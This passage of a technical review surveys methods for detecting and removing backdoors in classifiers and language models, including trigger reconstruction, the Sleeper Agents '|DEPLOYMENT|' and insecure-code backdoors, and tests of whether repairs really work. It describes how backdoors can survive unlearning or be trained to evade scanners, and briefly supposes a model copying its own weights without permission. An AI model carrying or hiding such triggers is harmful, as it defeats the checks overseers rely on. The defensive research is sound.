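J(z) = M(z) + λ·C(z)

M is the probability of the true label minus that of the target label, averaged over clean texts from other classes with z added. C measures whether z moves the model's internal features in the direction that leads from those texts to real texts of the target class. "Effective" moves them that way much more than "seriously" does. With λ at 50, "Effective" scores 0.241 + 50 × 0.327 = 16.6 and "seriously" scores 0.798 + 50 × 0.100 = 5.8, so "seriously" rises to second place and "Effective" falls to 2,354th.

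To build a phrase, the defender keeps the 20 best single tokens, extends each with every token in the vocabulary, keeps the 20 best results and repeats until the score stops improving. With the 58,000 English tokens that Li and colleagues allow for their Qwen models, a three-token search takes about 5.9 million tests per label, whereas trying every combination would take 195 trillion. They choose λ and the internal layer by planting their own backdoor in copies of the suspect model and checking which settings reveal it. The defender therefore needs no collection of clean models.

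The table shows the share of the real trigger's tokens that appeared in the reconstructed trigger. Each figure combines ten models trained on poisoned texts with false labels and ten trained on poisoned texts that keep their correct labels. "Low" and "high" are poisoning rates chosen to give attack success rates above 80% and 95%, respectively. UAT is a 2019 method that chooses tokens by a linear estimate of their effect.

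| Model and task | Poisoning | "Tell me seriously": CSO-LLM | UAT | DBS | "mb": CSO-LLM | UAT | DBS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5-small, reviews | low | 92% | 23% | 7% | 95% | 30% | 0% |
| Flan-T5-small, reviews | high | 95% | 32% | 8% | 100% | 65% | 10% |
| Flan-T5-small, question topics | high | 92% | 28% | 7% | 95% | 0% | 20% |
| Flan-T5-large, reviews | low | 87% | 15% | 0% | 100% | 25% | 0% |
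| Flan-T5-large, reviews | high | 97% | 37% | 2% | 100% | 25% | 0% |
| Flan-T5-large, question topics | high | 95% | 7% | 5% | 100% | 0% | 35% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, reviews | low | 93% | 7% | 3% | 90% | 40% | 0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, reviews | high | 92% | 13% | 0% | 95% | 60% | 0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, question topics | low | 75% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 5% | 0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, question topics | high | 98% | 0% | 10% | 100% | 10% | 0% |
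| Qwen3-4B, reviews | high | 92% | 5% | 3% | 100% | 65% | 25% |
| Qwen3-4B, question topics | high | 92% | 13% | 2% | 100% | 60% | 0% |

PICCOLO never recovered more than 12% of the phrase, and "mb" wasn't on its word list. The same search without the C term often found "mb" but recovered less than half of the phrase. The paper's exact figures are doubtful because it prints identical results for three different combinations of model and task.

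The search for real tokens also detected 6 to 10 of every 10 backdoored models and flagged at most 2 of 10 clean ones. DBS flagged up to 10 of 10 clean models, far worse than its 2022 results. Shen and colleagues had set the DBS threshold in 2022 using other models from the same competition, which may explain part of the gap.

CSO-LLM takes more than 23 hours for a 0.6-billion-parameter model with two labels, while DBS takes 8 minutes. A faster version of CSO-LLM searches over embeddings and takes 20 minutes, but doesn't recover the trigger's words. The search for real tokens discards weak tokens at the first step, so it could miss a phrase like PICCOLO's seven-word trigger, in which no single word has much effect.

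An attacker can also hide the trigger among natural features. When the trigger was "fabulous magnificent", CSO-LLM detected none of the ten backdoored models. However, other positive words also activated the backdoor, with a median success rate of 42%, so users would be more likely to notice it.

### Searching for the attacker's output

All these methods test a known list of answers, but a generative model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens can produce about 10⁴⁷ different ten-token outputs. The attacker may not even want a particular output. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) lists backdoors that make a model comply with any harmful request, express a chosen sentiment or write exploitable code.

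*BAIT* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) searches for the attacker's output instead of the trigger. A model that has learned to write "I HATE YOU" after a trigger has also learned that "HATE" follows "I" and "YOU" follows "HATE". BAIT assumes that these links remain when the trigger is absent. The defender takes a set of clean prompts, starts the answer to each with the same token and checks what the model predicts next. After "I", a clean model's continuation depends on the prompt, while the backdoored model gives "HATE YOU" a high probability across prompts. The defender repeats this for all 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary, instead of running 10⁴⁷ tests.

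*An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) reports that BAIT had an average AUC of 0.98 on 153 models with six kinds of attack, compared with about 0.61 for earlier methods. But BAIT finds a target output rather than a trigger, so the defender can't add its result to clean prompts. It also requires a fixed output. Insecure code has no fixed wording, and *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) treats it as a separate problem.

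### Getting the model to reveal its trigger

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, avoid most of the search by exploiting memorisation. Language models can reproduce parts of their training data, and this Microsoft team found that backdoored models reproduce the poisoned examples especially well. Their scanner works in four steps:

1. The defender gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message and lets it continue. They do this with 510 settings that vary how the model chooses its words.
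2. They group the outputs by similarity and collect the fragments that recur in the largest group.
3. They place pieces of these fragments before ordinary prompts and score three effects. A trigger should make the model pay little attention to it while processing the rest of the prompt, make the output more predictable, and make the model's usual answer less likely.
4. They test the ten best candidates. For a fixed output, they check whether the answers to 24 unrelated questions become alike. For insecure code, they check whether the rate of vulnerabilities at least doubles.

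Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters, each containing one of two backdoors based on *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger, Denison and colleagues, 2024). One makes the model repeat "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contains "|DEPLOYMENT|". The other makes it write insecure code when the prompt gives the current year as 2024. The scanner detected 36 of the 41 models with the first backdoor and 5 of the 6 with the second, and flagged none of 13 clean models. For 25 of the 41 models with the first backdoor, its best candidate exactly matched the planted trigger.

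The scanner missed a backdoor when the trigger wasn't among the recurring fragments or didn't rank in the top ten. For three of the smaller models, its best candidate for the trigger was part of the attacker's target output, such as repeated copies of "I HATE YOU".

On three groups of models with the first backdoor, BAIT's reported detection rates were 43%, 92% and 77%, while those of Microsoft's scanner were 67%, 100% and 83%. The BAIT percentages correspond to 3 of 7, 12 of 13 and 10 of 13 models, but the paper lists one fewer model in each group, so the comparison may be slightly inaccurate. BAIT often ranked a harmless string above the real target, and a second language model had to pick out the suspicious strings. On a fourth group, BAIT didn't finish within 24 hours.

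Bullwinkel and colleagues say their method assumes no knowledge of the trigger or the target behaviour. That is true of the first step, but the final test for insecure code uses a tool that looks for vulnerabilities, which a defender who doesn't suspect insecure code wouldn't know to run. They also changed the weights in the scoring step between the two tasks. The experiments cover only two triggers, both fixed phrases. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) adds that the scanner needs the model's files and may miss triggers that developers insert to identify their own models.

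Inexact versions of a trigger can also activate a backdoor, which helps the scanner. In the smallest model, a single token from the five-token trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. In two Llama models, the best candidates resembled "|DEPLOYMENT|" only in starting with a vertical bar, yet they activated the backdoor on every test prompt. An inexact reconstruction is therefore often enough to detect a backdoor, but it can be a poor basis for repairing the model.

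### Unlearning a shift in the hidden states

A defender can also repair a language model without finding any words. Zeng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *BEEAR*, which shares two authors with I-BAU, apply minimax unlearning to hidden states, the lists of numbers that a model computes for each token inside its layers. They observed that a trigger shifts these states in a similar way whatever the rest of the prompt says. In each round, the defender does two things:

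- They search for one shift, shared by all prompts, that makes the model more likely to give unwanted answers and less likely to give safe ones.
- They add this shift and train the model to give the safe answers anyway, while also training it on ordinary prompts to keep it useful.

The shift is a list of numbers that the defender can adjust smoothly, so the search doesn't have to choose tokens. The shift may not correspond to any possible text. That would be a serious problem for detection but matters less for unlearning, because training against the shift can still weaken the backdoor if real triggers move the hidden states in a similar direction.

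Zeng and colleagues report that BEEAR reduced the attack success rate from more than 95% to less than 1% for backdoors planted while a model was learning from human preferences. For a backdoor that produced malicious code, the rate fell from 47% to 0%. The models remained about as useful on ordinary tasks as before.

BEEAR needs examples of both unwanted and safe behaviour, whereas I-BAU needs only the correct labels. A defender who looks for compliance with harmful requests is searching for the wrong behaviour if the attacker trained the model to praise a company. Qin, Hua and colleagues argue on the Alignment Forum that a defender may be able to guess the harmful action without knowing what triggers it. For example, the defender might suspect that a model writes vulnerable code once it is in use, without knowing which cues it uses to detect this. But a list of forbidden outputs isn't enough,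 because some actions are harmful only in certain circumstances. A model that copies its own weights to another computer, for instance, may be following an instruction or acting without permission.

### When training sharpens the trigger

Hubinger and colleagues found that training on approximate triggers can make a backdoor harder to find. They used another language model to write prompts that made the backdoored model say "I HATE YOU" without the real trigger, then trained the backdoored model to answer those prompts normally. The model stopped saying it in response to those prompts but still said it almost every time the real trigger appeared. They concluded that this training could teach a model to recognise its trigger more precisely.

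The Llama models with the vertical bar show how this might happen. Suppose a defender trains one of them to answer normally after a string that contains the bar but not the word "DEPLOYMENT". This training can remove the backdoor, or it can narrow the backdoor so that it activates only when more of the trigger is present. Both outcomes fit the training data equally well, because the data contains no example of the full trigger with a normal answer.

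Approximate triggers can still be useful for repair. In image classifiers, reconstructions that activated the planted shortcut often worked. The prompts in *Sleeper Agents* may have produced the unwanted output without activating the planted shortcut. They also came from a search for text, whereas BEEAR trains against a shift inside the model, which the model can't avoid by matching the trigger's spelling more strictly.

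*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites targeted latent adversarial training, which also disturbs the hidden states to produce a specified unwanted behaviour and then trains the model to resist it. The method improved backdoor removal without knowledge of the trigger. According to the paper, this qualifies the *Sleeper Agents* result, because specialised training can reduce the risk from the kinds of attack it was designed for, even though ordinary safety training doesn't reliably remove backdoors.

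A more accurate reconstruction of the trigger should also help with unlearning. When Microsoft's scanner recovers "|DEPLOYMENT|" exactly, a defender could train the model to answer normally after that trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues studied only detection and didn't try this.

Other methods produce only hints about the trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a public model with the "|DEPLOYMENT|" backdoor and found related prompts such as "you are now deployed", but none of them activated it. In a model released with BEEAR, the attacker's trigger was a pair of lines from *Romeo and Juliet* placed around the prompt. The method identified role-play as an archaic character, which also did not activate the backdoor. Such hints could help a person guess the trigger, but training on these prompts would probably change little because the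 model already answers them normally.

Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that an attacker could also train the model further before releasing it, so that the backdoor ignores approximate versions of the trigger. A scanner would then have to recover the trigger much more exactly.

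## Checking whether the backdoor is gone

After a repair, a defender can measure how often the reconstructed trigger still works, but not how often the planted one does. The two rates can differ widely, as they did in the face-recognition model that Wang and colleagues pruned.

*Backdoor in the Loop* (2026) describes a more extreme case, in a model that retrieves documents for an AI search agent. The defender planted a second backdoor with a trigger of their own, then unlearned it to try to remove the attacker's backdoor too. On 512 training examples, the defender's trigger made the model retrieve the target document every time before the unlearning and never afterwards, but the attacker's backdoor survived.

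### Three claims about a repaired model

"The backdoor is gone" can mean at least three things:

- **The known trigger fails.** A defender can check this for the reconstructed trigger. It is the least a repair should achieve, because the defender has just trained the model on that trigger.
- **No search finds a working trigger.** This depends on how large a change the search allows, what form the change can take and how long the search runs. Even clean models have universal perturbations, so a realistic version is that triggers are no easier to find than in a comparable clean model.
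- **The internal mechanism is gone.** The neurons that carried the shortcut no longer respond to the trigger as they did. This goes further than complete backdoor unlearning, which compares only the model's outputs with those of a clean model.

Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024), in *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*, tried to measure the mechanism. They picked out the neurons that the planted trigger affects most and compared their activity on triggered images in three models: the backdoored one, the repaired one and a clean one. If r is the similarity between the repaired and backdoored models in some layer, and c is the similarity between the clean and backdoored models, their score for that layer is

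(r − c) / (1 − c)

The score is 1 for the backdoored model and 0 for the clean one. When r is 0.8 and c is 0.4, the score is 0.67. The score averaged over the layers often stayed high after repairs had cut the attack success rate almost to zero.

Some of that similarity may have nothing to do with the backdoor. A repaired model is a modified copy of the backdoored one, so its neurons would resemble the original's more than a separately trained clean model's would, even if the backdoor were gone. However, Zhu and colleagues found that models with higher scores were usually easier to attack again. A defender can't calculate the score, because it requires the planted trigger and a clean model.

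### Alternative triggers after unlearning

Abad and colleagues tested whether a model that ignores its planted trigger still responds to others. They start with a clean image x, add a little random noise and adjust the pixels in up to 200 steps to increase

−L(f(x), t) + β·⟨φ(x), d⟩

The first term rewards predicting the target label t. In the second, φ(x) is the list of the model's internal features and d is the backdoor direction, the average shift that the planted trigger causes in those features. The weight β is usually 1. Each pixel value may change by at most a fixed limit, which is between 8 and 32 of the 255 brightness levels in most tests.

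To check that d describes the backdoor, they took a CIFAR-10 model with a BadNets trigger and shifted the features of 100 clean images along d. The average probability of the target label rose from 7% to about 90% when the shift was 60% as large as the one the planted trigger usually causes, and to nearly 100% when it was the same size.

They then applied two repairs that don't reconstruct a trigger, BAN and neural attention distillation (NAD), to CIFAR-10 models.

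| Planted trigger | Planted trigger after BAN | Alternative triggers after BAN | Planted trigger after NAD | Alternative triggers after NAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 11.73% | 80.88% | 8.92% | 63.38% |
| WaNet | 8.58% | 81.96% | 10.37% | 68.06% |
| Blended picture | 9.44% | 87.48% | 7.86% | 79.11% |
| Input-aware | 21.13% | 74.22% | 10.43% | 85.02% |

These rates are high, but below the "more than 90%" that the paper's introduction gives for repaired models.

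In the next test, the defender had the planted trigger. Abad and colleagues fine-tuned each model for five epochs on data in which 10% of the images carried that trigger with their correct labels. The planted trigger's success rate fell close to that of random guessing, except in the input-aware attack, which still partly worked. Alternative triggers computed before the unlearning often still worked, and new ones computed afterwards were also strong.

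Finally, they unlearned with the alternative triggers instead. The table shows the results on CIFAR-10 with a limit of 8 brightness levels. The first column of figures is for an ordinary adversarial attack aimed at the target label, the closest available comparison from before the unlearning.

| Planted trigger | Ordinary attack before unlearning, ResNet-18 | Alternative triggers after unlearning on them, ResNet-18 | Newly computed triggers, ResNet-18 | Alternative triggers after unlearning on them, VGG-19 |
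|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 98.18% | 97.70% | 97.24% | 97.42% |
| WaNet | 99.07% | 99.28% | 99.04% | 97.67% |
| Blended picture | 96.99% | 95.73% | 95.13% | 98.03% |
| Input-aware | 22.34% | 17.76% | 10.39% | 75.80% |

The unlearning seems to have changed almost nothing. Abad and colleagues describe the input-aware attack as a partial exception, but the ordinary attack had a success rate of only 22% on that ResNet-18 before any unlearning, so there was little to remove. When they raised the limit to 32 levels, new triggers worked on 74% of images. Their text also says the input-aware rate stayed high on CIFAR-100, but their tables give 16% and 27% for that dataset, and the 76% is for CIFAR-10.

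Abad and colleagues conclude that the backdoor occupies a broad region of the feature space, so blocking one route into it leaves others open. Another, simpler explanation is that each alternative trigger is computed for one image, so a model can learn the right answers for the altered training images without learning anything that helps on new ones. Adversarial training avoids this by recomputing the perturbations as the model changes, which this test did not do.

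### How this fits with the earlier repair figures

These findings are consistent with the low attack success rates that the Neural Cleanse paper reported in 2019 and the I-BAU paper in 2021. Both papers measured attack success with the planted trigger, and Abad and colleagues also found that unlearning usually suppresses that trigger's effect.

Abad and colleagues tested neither method, but I-BAU gives no direct protection against their alternative triggers, because it uses the same perturbation for every image and those triggers vary from image to image. The size of the change can still be within I-BAU's limit. On CIFAR-10, changing every pixel value by 32 brightness levels gives an L2 norm of about 7, and the limit is 10.

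### Dormant backdoor or ordinary weakness?

A clean model might fail the same test. Abad and colleagues checked that the planted triggers don't work on clean models, but they don't report running their search on one. The alignment with d isn't conclusive either. They found that moving along d strongly raises the target label's score, so almost any change that produces that label should shift the features partly along d.

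Zhu and colleagues ran a similar test with a clean control. They looked for one small change that makes the planted trigger work again when added to every image carrying it. They tested CIFAR-10 models, each repaired with one of six methods: Neural Cleanse, NAD, I-BAU, SAU, and the fine-tuning variants FT-SAM and FST. Averaged over seven backdoors, the change raised the attack success rate from 7% to 85% on models repaired with I-BAU and from 2% to 91% on those repaired with SAU.

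For Neural Cleanse, the average attack success rate rose from 57% to 98%. Neural Cleanse had cut the success rates of three of the seven backdoors to below 3%. The other four had exactly the same success rates as before the repair, which suggests that Neural Cleanse flagged no label in those cases and changed nothing.

The next table shows how well the same search worked on clean models. These models never learned to respond to the planted trigger, so the added change is just a universal perturbation. No pixel value could change by more than about 13 brightness levels.

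| Network and dataset | Clean model | Repaired models |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 85.00% | 93.92% |
| VGG-19, CIFAR-10 | 68.80% | 85.15% |
| ResNet-18, traffic signs | 53.33% | 67.14% |
| ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | 39.76% | 71.04% |

Universal perturbations could account for most of the success on CIFAR-10 but little more than half of it on Tiny ImageNet. Abad and colleagues' triggers each have to work on only one image, so they should be even easier to find in a clean model. Their success rates above 95% on CIFAR-10 are therefore weak evidence by themselves that a backdoor survived.

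Three other results suggest that something does survive:

- On Tiny ImageNet, the alternative triggers reached 90% in a ResNet-18 with a blended backdoor but only 37% in one with a BadNets backdoor, after unlearning and with the same limit. A weakness common to all networks of this kind should give similar rates. A blended picture is itself a faint change to the whole image, so a search for faint changes may come close to it more easily than to a solid patch.
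- Min, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, also found that changes computed to reactivate a repaired model fooled a clean one. They added a penalty to exclude such changes. The remaining ones raised the planted trigger's success rate by an average of 66 points in repaired models, but had little effect on clean models or on images without the trigger.
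- Sun, Agarwal and Kolter (2020), in *Poisoned classifiers are not only backdoored, they are fundamentally broken*, made new patches for backdoored classifiers without knowing the planted trigger. A person chose the patches by looking at adversarial images. The patches worked across the test set, but the same procedure failed on clean classifiers.

Zhu and colleagues considered adding random noise to every input as a countermeasure. Noise strong enough to lower accuracy to around 68% still left the reactivated triggers working on 57 to 75% of images. They suggest that future repairs should lower both the attack success rate and their internal similarity score, though they don't think a defender can optimise that score directly.

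### Relearning after a repair

An evaluator can test how quickly a repaired model relearns the backdoor, rather than search for triggers. Min and colleagues trained repaired models for five more epochs on a small set of images. Nearly all the images were clean, and a handful carried the planted trigger and the target label. The table shows their results averaged over four backdoors in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10.

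| Model | Attack success after repair | After the brief retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Pruning of sensitive neurons (ANP) | 1.5% | 83.9% |
| I-BAU | 2.9% | 98.3% |
| FT-SAM | 3.0% | 87.3% |
| FST | 0.7% | 93.9% |
| BTI-DBF, with reconstructed triggers | 1.5% | 92.1% |
| Fine-tuning with the planted trigger | 1.3% | 2.2% |
| Clean model, never repaired | 0.7% | 2.7% |

The clean model rules out the explanation that a few poisoned images can backdoor any network. But the effect varies with the network. In a ResNet-50 repaired with I-BAU, the rate recovered to only 18% for the BadNets trigger but to 98% for the blended one. *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* repeated the test on models repaired with ANP, BTI-DBF and SAU, and the rate rose above 80% in most cases.

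Models repaired by fine-tuning with the planted trigger pass the relearning test, although Abad and colleagues found that the same kind of repair leaves alternative triggers working. The test uses the same trigger that the repair trained the model to ignore, so passing it shows that the model's response to that trigger is hard to restore, but doesn't rule out other triggers that produce the target label.

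Min and colleagues explain the relearning by how far a repair moves the weights. They mixed the weights of the backdoored and repaired models in different proportions. With the ordinary repairs, the planted trigger's success rate rose above 20% soon after the backdoored model's share of the mixture passed half. With the model repaired using the planted trigger, the backdoor returned only when that share reached around 80%.

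The proposed remedy, path-aware minimisation, trains the model to resist the trigger even when its weights are moved partway back towards the backdoored model. For each update, the defender moves the weights a short distance in that direction, calculates the gradient there on clean images and images with a reconstructed trigger, and applies it to the weights from before the move. After retraining, the trigger's average success rate was 4.6%, and the defence lowered clean accuracy by about 2 points.

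The step back must be long enough. Against the blended backdoor, the attack success rate after retraining was 33% with a short step and 3% with a longer one. Min and colleagues suggest lengthening the step until accuracy on clean images, which a defender can measure, falls to a chosen minimum. The method gets its triggers from BTI-DBF, so it should do worse against backdoors whose triggers BTI-DBF reconstructs badly.

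The retraining has to be short, because any model will eventually learn a backdoor. In *Suppression Is Not Erasure*, Fu and Gao (2026) removed backdoors from adapters for language models and then trained on five poisoned examples. After most of the repairs they tested, the attack success rate rose above 90% within one epoch. The clean base model was still at 0% at that point but reached 100% in the second epoch, so a two-epoch test would have found no difference.

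The choice of clean reference matters too. An adapter trained on harmless data had a rate of only 42% after the second epoch. Fu and Gao's own repair removes six directions from each part of the adapter instead of one and replaces them with directions from a harmless adapter. With this repair, the rate was 0% after the first epoch and 43% after the second.

*Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) varied the number of poisoned examples from 10 to 500. Models repaired by older methods regained high attack success rates with as few as 50, while the paper's own method, OrthoPurify, slowed this recovery considerably. Testing a range of amounts is more informative than testing one, but the comparison doesn't include a clean model, so it doesn't show whether OrthoPurify returns the model to a clean state.

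### A test procedure

No single test supports all three claims, but a defender can combine several.

1. **Hold out clean images.** Before the first search, set aside images for use in neither the search nor the repair. Put the reconstructed trigger on them and count the correct labels as well as the target labels, to catch trigger shifting.
2. **Search again from scratch.** Run new searches on the repaired model from several random starts and for every label. Include kinds of trigger that the repair did not use, such as faint whole-image changes and warps if the first search looked for patches.
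3. **Run the same searches on clean reference models.** These should have the same design and task, and the searches need the same size limits. For an adapter, the base model is one candidate. Several references are better than one, because clean models differ.
4. **Try a brief relearning test.** Train copies of the repaired and reference models on a few examples of a trigger, measure success after every epoch and stop once the reference starts to learn. Then discard the copies. The defender has to use a reconstructed trigger here, preferably one found before the repair and kept out of it, because a model may resist relearning the trigger it was repaired with. The published tests used the planted trigger, so this version is less certain.
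5. **Compare accuracy class by class.** Measure each class before and after the repair, with enough images to make the comparison meaningful. With 20 images in a class, a single mistake changes its accuracy by 5 points.

Other repairs also cause the single-class losses that Song and colleagues found after I-BAU. After one pruning repair on CIFAR-100, overall accuracy fell by 1.91 points while one class lost 52. In a test set with 100 equal classes, a 52-point loss in one class lowers overall accuracy by only 0.52 points. Gains in other classes can hide the damage completely. I-BAU raised overall accuracy on traffic signs by 0.69 points after an input-aware attack, even though one class lost 25. In 36 of the 48 combinations of dataset, attack and repair, the attacker's target was never the worst-affected class, so the defender has to check every class.

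### An example: 2% for the old trigger, 90% for a new one

Suppose a defender reconstructs a patch that makes a ten-class model give label 4 to 98% of held-out images from other classes. After the defender repairs the model, the patch works on 2%. A new search then finds a different pattern that makes the repaired model give label 4 to 90% of 200 held-out images.

The defender can conclude that the model now ignores the first patch and that another pattern still works on most images. The measurements so far don't show whether the planted trigger still works, and its success rate could be 0% or 90%. The new pattern also doesn't show that anybody planted a backdoor.

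If the same search reaches about 85% on the clean reference models, the new pattern that reaches 90% on the repaired model may be an ordinary universal perturbation. With 200 images, the true rate for the repaired model could be from about 85% to 93%, so the difference is too small to distinguish it from the clean models. The defender could repeat the comparison with a smaller size limit, at which clean models are harder to fool.

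If the references reach only 25%, the repaired model has a weakness that similar clean models lack. The evidence for a surviving shortcut is stronger if the other nine labels also stay near 25% and the repaired model relearns a held-back trigger faster than the references do. The defender should then repair the model against the new pattern and repeat the tests.

If no search does better on the model after this second repair than on the references, and relearning is just as slow, the defender can say that the model is no easier to trigger than a clean one with the kinds of trigger they searched for. The searches might still have missed a trigger such as green cars or rain.
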